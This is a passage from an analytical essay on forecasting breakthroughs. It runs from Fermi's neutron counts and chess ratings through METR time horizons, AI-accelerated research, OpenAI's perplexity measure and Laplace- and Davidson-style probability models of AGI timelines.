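or about one in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of bad judgement. But language models that reason better will do better on all four. If the outcomes depended entirely on one such improvement, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest of the figures, 2.3%, or about one in 43. The truth is somewhere in between. Minerva's result on MATH also hurt forecasters in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and the Olympiad gold counted against both the tournament's participants and Christiano, so adding up the misses from separate contests counts some of the same surprises twice.

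## Measurements that show how far there is to go

Forecasters depend less on opinion when they can measure how far a technology has come and know how far it has to go. In Chicago in November 1942, for example, as workers added layers of graphite and uranium to the first reactor, or "pile", Fermi's team counted neutrons and calculated how many more layers the pile needed.

### Counting neutrons in Chicago

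A chain reaction sustains itself when the multiplication factor, k (the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to), reaches 1. Physicists can detect k approaching 1 from below, because uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself and each of them starts a short chain. On average such a chain contains

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. So the neutron count in a growing pile climbs more and more steeply, while 1 divided by the count falls towards zero and gets there when k is 1.

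When physicists began measuring k in July 1941, nobody knew whether uranium and graphite could reach a k of 1, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*. They tested blocks about eight feet wide and ten feet high, far too small to sustain a reaction. They calculated k for an endless block of the same material from the rate at which neutrons thinned out with distance from a source. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives values from about 1.03 for uranium oxide to 1.07 for uranium metal. Since these were above 1, a large enough pile would sustain a reaction, and the remaining question was how large it had to be.

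Fermi's report, which the American government declassified in 1951, also gives the measurements from the construction itself. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and counted its activity in the morning:

| Layers | Counts per minute | Radius² ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
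| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – |

The last column corrects for size. If k for an endless block had been 1, the count would have grown with the square of the pile's radius and the column would have stayed constant. Instead the column fell steadily, and Fermi's curve reached zero at about the 56th layer. *Chicago Pile 1*, a history of the reactor, places his forecast between the 56th and 57th layers. The team stopped after the 57th, and with all the control strips out k was about 1.0006.

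The earlier block tests had also been accurate. For the mixture of materials in the finished pile, they imply a critical radius of about 367 cm, 3% more than Fermi's figure of 355 cm for the pile itself. Fermi had prepared for a larger error in the other direction. The pile stood inside a tent of rubberised balloon fabric so that the team could pump out the air if the pile fell slightly short of criticality.

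However, a simple extrapolation made early on would have given too low a number of layers. A straight line through the figures for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at layer 47 or 48. A line through those for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through those for 51 and 54 does so at layer 56. The real curve bent, probably in part because the builders had put their best materials near the centre. Even with an ideal instrument, the forecast became precise only when the pile was nearly finished.

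Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* reports that Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the pile after the last layer was added on 1 December, and were certain that it would run once someone withdrew the control rods. Fermi had reportedly given a chain reaction a 10% chance in 1939, but on 2 December he was so confident that he stopped for lunch shortly before the pile started, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

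The prediction was possible because the team could measure a quantity that tracked progress towards the chain reaction, and knew the value at which the reaction would begin. They could therefore work out how many layers remained, but to predict the date they also had to know how fast pure graphite and uranium would arrive. Fusion researchers can likewise measure their triple product and know the value needed for ignition, but their progress stalled when nobody built the next machine.

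### Chess ratings

Computer chess also met both conditions. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. Someone 100 points behind should score about 36%, and someone level with the opponent 50%. Programs could play in human tournaments and earn ratings too, and the world champion's rating showed how far they had to go. Garry Kasparov's was about 2,800 in the 1990s.

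The chess program Mac Hack reached a rating of roughly 1,500 in American tournaments in the late 1960s, and Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983. Counting from 1967, programs gained about 47 points a year. At that rate they would have gained the remaining 550 points, to reach 2,800, by about 1995. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997, so the extrapolation was about two years early. American ratings also tended to run higher than international ones, and correcting for this would bring the date closer to 1997. Ray Kurzweil, whose later predictions were much less accurate, extended the same trend in a 1990 book and expected computers to beat the best players by 2000.

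Two years of progress added about 94 rating points, and a player rated that far below an opponent can win a short match with some luck. Extrapolating the ratings therefore could not have predicted the year of the first victory much more precisely than to within two years. It was still far more accurate than Simon and Newell's 1957 guess of ten years, made when there was no trend to extend. The ratings gave a good date because they measure success at winning chess games, which was the goal, but there is no agreed test of this kind for AGI.

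### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress in AI today is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A podcast interview with one of the researchers, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% time horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, though the model itself may not work for that long.

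METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of almost 12 hours. Extending both trends from there gives these dates:

| Task length for a skilled person | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
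|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |

The time horizon therefore meets the first condition reasonably well. It does not meet the second, because nobody knows which row of the table, if either, would amount to AGI, whereas physicists in 1942 knew what k = 1 meant. A project that takes a person a year might need abilities that no shorter task tests, such as learning from months of mistakes, or it might consist of many short tasks that a model can already do.

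The required success rate matters as much as the length of the task. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Closing that tenfold gap would take about one or two years, depending on which of the two growth rates holds.

Small error rates add up in long jobs. If a job needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete only about 54% of these jobs correctly, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. An AI can therefore prove a theorem that no mathematician could prove and still be too unreliable for ordinary office work. Meeting any definition of AGI that covers all tasks depends more on this reliability than on the records companies announce.

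Another weakness is that the tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, which is seldom true of a whole job. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models, so the highest estimates depend on a handful of results. The title of one study on METR's website says that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The method also requires a human completion time for every task, so it cannot easily cover work that no person has managed to do, such as the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

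Some of the speed-up may reflect what companies train their models to do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not concentrated on this kind of work. A forecaster who had chosen that measure would have seen steady progress during the years when the time horizon began growing twice as fast.

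### How fast AI speeds up AI research

A measure of how much AI contributes to its own development would be more useful for judging how near AGI is, because that contribution could shorten all the other estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on unreleased models.

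The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain.

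dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic reading of the same points on the graph, in which the scores jumped once, with the large Mythos model, and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. A jump from building a bigger model might not happen again soon, while a feedback loop between AI and AI research would continue. Outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since its own team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

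#### Anthropic's threshold

Unlike the time horizon, this measure has an official threshold. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to treat progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

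In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

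Fermi could tell a pile with a k of 1.0006 from one with a k just below 1, and that difference decided whether the reaction would grow. The acceleration estimate of 1.97 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish it from 2, and nothing special happens at 2. Anthropic chose that number as a sensible point for taking more care. Counting expected progress is also sensible for that purpose, because a company that waited for proof might act too late. However, it makes the announcement of 10 November itself a judgement by insiders about how near a breakthrough was, and only partly a measurement.

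#### Is there an equivalent of k?

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' labour. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not sped up, so better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

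That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed just as much.

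In theory, AI research has something like the multiplication factor. If each improvement in AI leads to a larger next improvement, even with a fixed amount of computing power, progress keeps accelerating by itself. If each leads to a smaller one, the acceleration fades. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's assessment, he thought the first step was much stronger than he had previously believed. He was less sure of the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back. He concluded that fully automated AI research was nearer than he had thought, but that runaway progress afterwards was far from inevitable. Nobody has measured the strength of the whole loop, so people know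 roughly what the threshold is but not how close they are to it.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a simpler measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The first and largest stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model gives each possible token a probability, and its loss is

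−(the average of log p),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same information in another form: a model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for those models.

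The loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit one line to the models up to that month and another to later models, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of code.

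Pachocki also admits he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The link between 0.76 and mathematics became clear only after the models had done the mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. Like the time horizon, loss tracks progress, but nobody knows what value would mark the breakthrough.

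This measure of loss also misses much of the progress. After pretraining, companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't affect the loss. Mowshowitz read the graph as showing that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Someone who watched only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress in the years when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

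Pachocki wanted AI companies to use the measure to set common limits, which none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on 30 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

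Kaplan gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Before October 2025 the index rose by about 15 points a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress at that pace. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. He estimated that among those with equal perplexity, scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall.

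The two companies' curves can't be compared directly either, because each measured loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Researchers could correct for both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but that would still not show which value to watch for.

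### When trends break

All these extrapolations assume that a trend will continue. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) investigated how often trends break by examining 37 technological trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new superconductor in 1987.

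About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this size. But the researchers had asked people to suggest cases of sudden progress, so the share among ordinary technologies must be lower. Even in this collection, such jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of trend.

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. They increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of earlier progress would have. They were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive. Chemists had improved explosives slowly for centuries, and nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima by extending that trend. But physicists who measured k, the neutron multiplication factor, from 1941 onwards saw the change coming. A wind tunnel similarly let the Wrights calculate the power an aeroplane needed, while others were judging progress by the number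 of crashes.

The rarity of large jumps should give AI forecasters little reassurance, because the study's measure hardly works for trends that are already fast. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is an increase of more than 100,000 times, so a model could improve a thousandfold overnight without counting as even a ten-year jump. The study also looked for sudden jumps, whereas the recent surprises in AI have mostly been changes in the rate of progress. Time horizons began growing roughly twice as fast in about 2024, and OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast in early 2026. Forecasts that extended the older trends would have been wrong within months, and neither change would appear on AI Impacts' list.

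## Probability models of when a breakthrough arrives

Fermi could measure his progress by counting neutrons, but people waiting for a discovery often have nothing to measure. A forecaster can still build a probability model from how long people have been trying and how long similar efforts took. The simplest models also help us judge whether anyone could have known that a breakthrough was near.

### A constant chance every year

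The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays at 2%, the average remaining wait is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years however long people have already waited, just as it was always twenty years in the earlier example of a 5% chance. But the chance that the breakthrough comes within two years is always

1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

If a perfect judge said "fifty years on average" about 25 separate breakthroughs, about one of them would arrive within two years. Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 could therefore have been a fair summary of what he knew. Half of such breakthroughs would arrive within about 35 years, and 13% would take more than a century.

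### Steps that people can count

Now suppose that a machine requires five steps in a fixed order. Engineers have a 10% chance each year of completing the step they are on, and never complete more than one in a year. The average wait at the start is again 50 years, but it shrinks as they make progress:

| Situation | Average wait | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| One step at 2% a year, however long people have waited | 50 years | 4% |
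| Five steps, none completed | 50 years | 0% |
| Five steps, four completed | 10 years | 19% |

The one-step model fits a missing discovery such as fission. Before December 1938 physicists had no list of remaining steps, and Szilard was about to give up on a chain reaction. The five-step model fits engineering better. It fits the Chicago reactor best, because Fermi's team could count the layers left to add. Engineers can still find that their list was too short, as the Americans did when plutonium turned out to need a different kind of bomb.

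Some searches for a discovery fit neither model. Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one. If exactly one of 92 elements could sustain a chain reaction, each failure would raise the chance that the next test would succeed, from 1 in 92 at the start to 1 in 46 halfway through. But Szilard couldn't be sure that any element would work, and each failure also made it less likely that one would.

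### Laplace's rule

These examples assume that the forecaster knows the hazard rate, which nobody does for something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate an unknown chance from a record of successes and failures. He assumed that, before any trials, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

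1 ÷ (n + 2).

*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, derives the rule by imagining balls rolled at random across a table. The place where the first ball stops represents the unknown chance of success. Each later ball is a trial, which succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the first. After n failures, n balls lie to the right of the first. The n + 1 balls leave n + 2 gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Only one gap is to the left of the first ball, so the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

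Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He counted 64 years of failure from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2020. The chance of success in the next year was therefore 1 in 66, and the chance of failure in all of the next 16 years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

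That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives only 12% for the remaining ten years. In the meantime AI has gone from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but under this rule, progress short of complete success doesn't affect the estimate.

The answer also depends on when the forecaster starts counting and what counts as a trial. These are Davidson's results, all calculated as of 2020:

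| Start of counting | One trial | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800, the Industrial Revolution | A year | 7% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | A year | 20% |
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | A year | 43% |
| 1956 | A year's work by one researcher | 71% |

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while a colleague who treats it as ten trials gets 48%. They recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without the event, the chance of another t years without it is

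1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

This gives the seismologists a probability of 50%. For AGI it gives 20% again, because after 64 years, counting in months instead of years barely changes the estimate. Counting the amount of research instead of years has a larger effect, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956.

Both formulas are much too optimistic at the start. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson compares this to judging that a building finished a month ago will probably stand for about another month, when anyone who knows about buildings has good reason to expect it to last longer.

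### Davidson's replacement

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the opening guess of 50%. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success next year is

1 ÷ (N + n),

where 1/N is the chance that a sensible person would have given to the first year of work, and n is again the number of failures. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past and present efforts. He gave most weight to the first, ambitious goals that researchers in a scientific field had set themselves. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to correct for leaving out failures. The second group was technologies that transformed work and society, with only two clear examples, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The third was other ambitious technologies that scientists are now pursuing. If the model gave each of these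 a high chance of success, it would predict far more breakthroughs than usually occur. The fourth was mathematical conjectures, which he thought were least like AGI.

He settled on a starting chance of 1/300 per year in 1956, and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. After 64 years of failure, the yearly chance falls only to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The failures are also weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who thought in 1956 that there was a 20% chance AGI was impossible should have raised that only to 23% by 2020.

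Davidson then tried two other kinds of trial: each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, and each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Both were growing unusually fast, so more trials would fit into each coming year. His summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives these chances of AGI by 2036:

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
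| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All approaches combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

#### Objections

One academic who reviewed Davidson's report called it the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but would not bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer disliked expressing so much ignorance as a single probability. A person may give heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for one that nobody has examined, but the difference in knowledge may justify different decisions. The reviewer also thought Davidson paid too little attention to change over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, forecasters should recalculate after each one, and a war or a hostile government could also change the chances.

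A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the model useless. They argued that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one whose chance of success is informative about later trials.

Davidson agreed that the constant chance was unrealistic, but argued that it mattered little. He tested versions in which AGI consists of several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. With 100 achievements instead of one, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 6.9%. The change is small because Davidson deliberately left out information about how many achievements are already complete. The result answers the objection to the constant chance, but it supports the reviewer's point about breakthroughs, because dividing AGI into achievements is most useful to a forecaster who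 can see which ones are complete.

#### What has happened since

Davidson imagined someone isolated since 1956 who was told each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He calculated that his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and it had not.

Spending has grown faster than his cautious assumption, which was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In the model, faster spending growth means more chances of success in each coming year, but also more failed trials so far.

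Most of the important news since 2021 is about what AI systems can do, and the person in isolation never hears it. Davidson warned that a probability model of this kind may not be useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. In 2021 people could reasonably disagree about whether it was. By late 2026, the person in isolation would learn far more from an hour with a leading AI system than from seventy years of annual reports.

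### How long conjectures stay open

A mathematical conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Conjectures are convenient for measuring hazard rates because there are many of them, and the dates when they were posed and settled are usually known. The waits vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the Adams conjecture, which took eight years to settle, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

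In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out those still unsolved.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 84 of them still open. A model in which each open conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being proved each year fitted about as well as any other. They warned against firm conclusions because they had too little data and conditions had changed too much, with enormous growth in the number of mathematicians. They still offered a best guess of a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

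That figure looks too high for their own model. At 1% a year, a problem still open in 2012 has about a 12% chance of being solved by 2024, and 2% annual growth in the number of mathematicians adds only a percentage point or two. But 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, so they may have counted the four decades that had already passed without a solution. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, which is consistent with either figure.

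Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a similar study by AI Impacts. It counted each open conjecture as having lasted at least until the time of the study, instead of leaving it out. Half the conjectures were still open after 117 years, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 170 that an open conjecture is resolved in a given year. Davidson used this rate for his fourth group and got a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

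Both lists have gaps. A conjecture proved within a few years may never become famous enough for Wikipedia, which makes the measured hazard too low. People may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which makes the estimate too high. A reader of *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* noticed that AI Impacts' data seemed to contain no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020. With about 84 open problems, as in Hisano and Sornette's list, a hazard of 1 in 170 should have produced about three proofs in that period. Hao Huang proved the well-known sensitivity conjecture in 2019, so AI Impacts' list was probably out of date.

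Sempere (2023) set up a test of Laplace's rule by using it to predict how many open conjectures mathematicians would settle, and promised to check the predictions after three, five and ten years. A commenter pointed out that the solution rates of different conjectures probably rise and fall together. If so, the results for a hundred conjectures are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

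### What AI did to the rate

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years at the start of 2026. Laplace's rule put the chance of a proof that year at 1 in 168, almost exactly AI Impacts' average rate. AI proved it in November, two months after solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open when the year began. If each had an independent 1 in 170 chance of being solved that year, the chance of at least two being solved was about 1 in 2,000. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1%, it was about 1 in 700. It is far more likely that the old rate no longer applied and that the problems were not independent, because the same kind of AI system could work on all of them.

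Earlier signs of this appeared among less famous problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American reported that language models at first helped with these mostly by searching the literature, but that in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Literature searches complicate the count, since a problem may look newly solved when the answer was already in an old paper.

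According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models then solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof. This result was published by April, so a forecaster that spring already had good reason to drop the old rate.

The old rate was the chance of a breakthrough per year, and a year used to contain a fairly predictable amount of mathematical work. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. That is 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, though an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a mathematician's. AI also drew more people into the work. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support, took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He became one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site.

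Long before ChatGPT, the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century", after a short golden age in which they helped people with the duller parts (quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). A century is too long for the prediction to show much skill at timing. But Gowers was considering what computers might learn to do, which he could not have worked out from a count of past proofs.

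Extending the new rate would be just as risky. Two of six problems solved in one year would suggest an annual hazard of 33%, but AI may have solved the problems that suited it best and left harder ones. Someone interviewed by Live Science expected "thousands of conjectures suddenly being solved", which would "initially seem quite impressive". Such a burst could slow down once the easier problems run out.

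### Checking confidence in both directions

These models are poor tools for predicting when a breakthrough will arrive, but better for seeing what a confident forecast depends on. In Laplace's rule and the simplest version of Davidson's model, the most likely single year for AGI is always the next one, whether the forecast is made in 1957 or 2027.

A sceptic in 2020 might have given AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 because researchers had been failing to build it since 1956. In Davidson's simplest model, those failures justify so low a figure only if the sceptic already believed in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within about 1,500 years. Otherwise, the sceptic needs separate evidence that current methods are inadequate.

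The models don't support an enthusiast who says 90% by 2030 either. Even Laplace's starting point, which is too generous, gave only 20% by 2036 when counting in years. Nearly all of the enthusiast's confidence must therefore come from what AI systems can already do and how fast they are improving. That may be excellent evidence, and the two should be arguing about it.

A base rate can be the starting point for that argument. Suppose someone begins with a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the AI results of 2026 are ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds become 10 to 19, or 34%. With a factor of fifty, they become 50 to 19, or 72%. No historical list provides that factor, and two people who disagree about it will reach very different probabilities even if they start from the same base rate.
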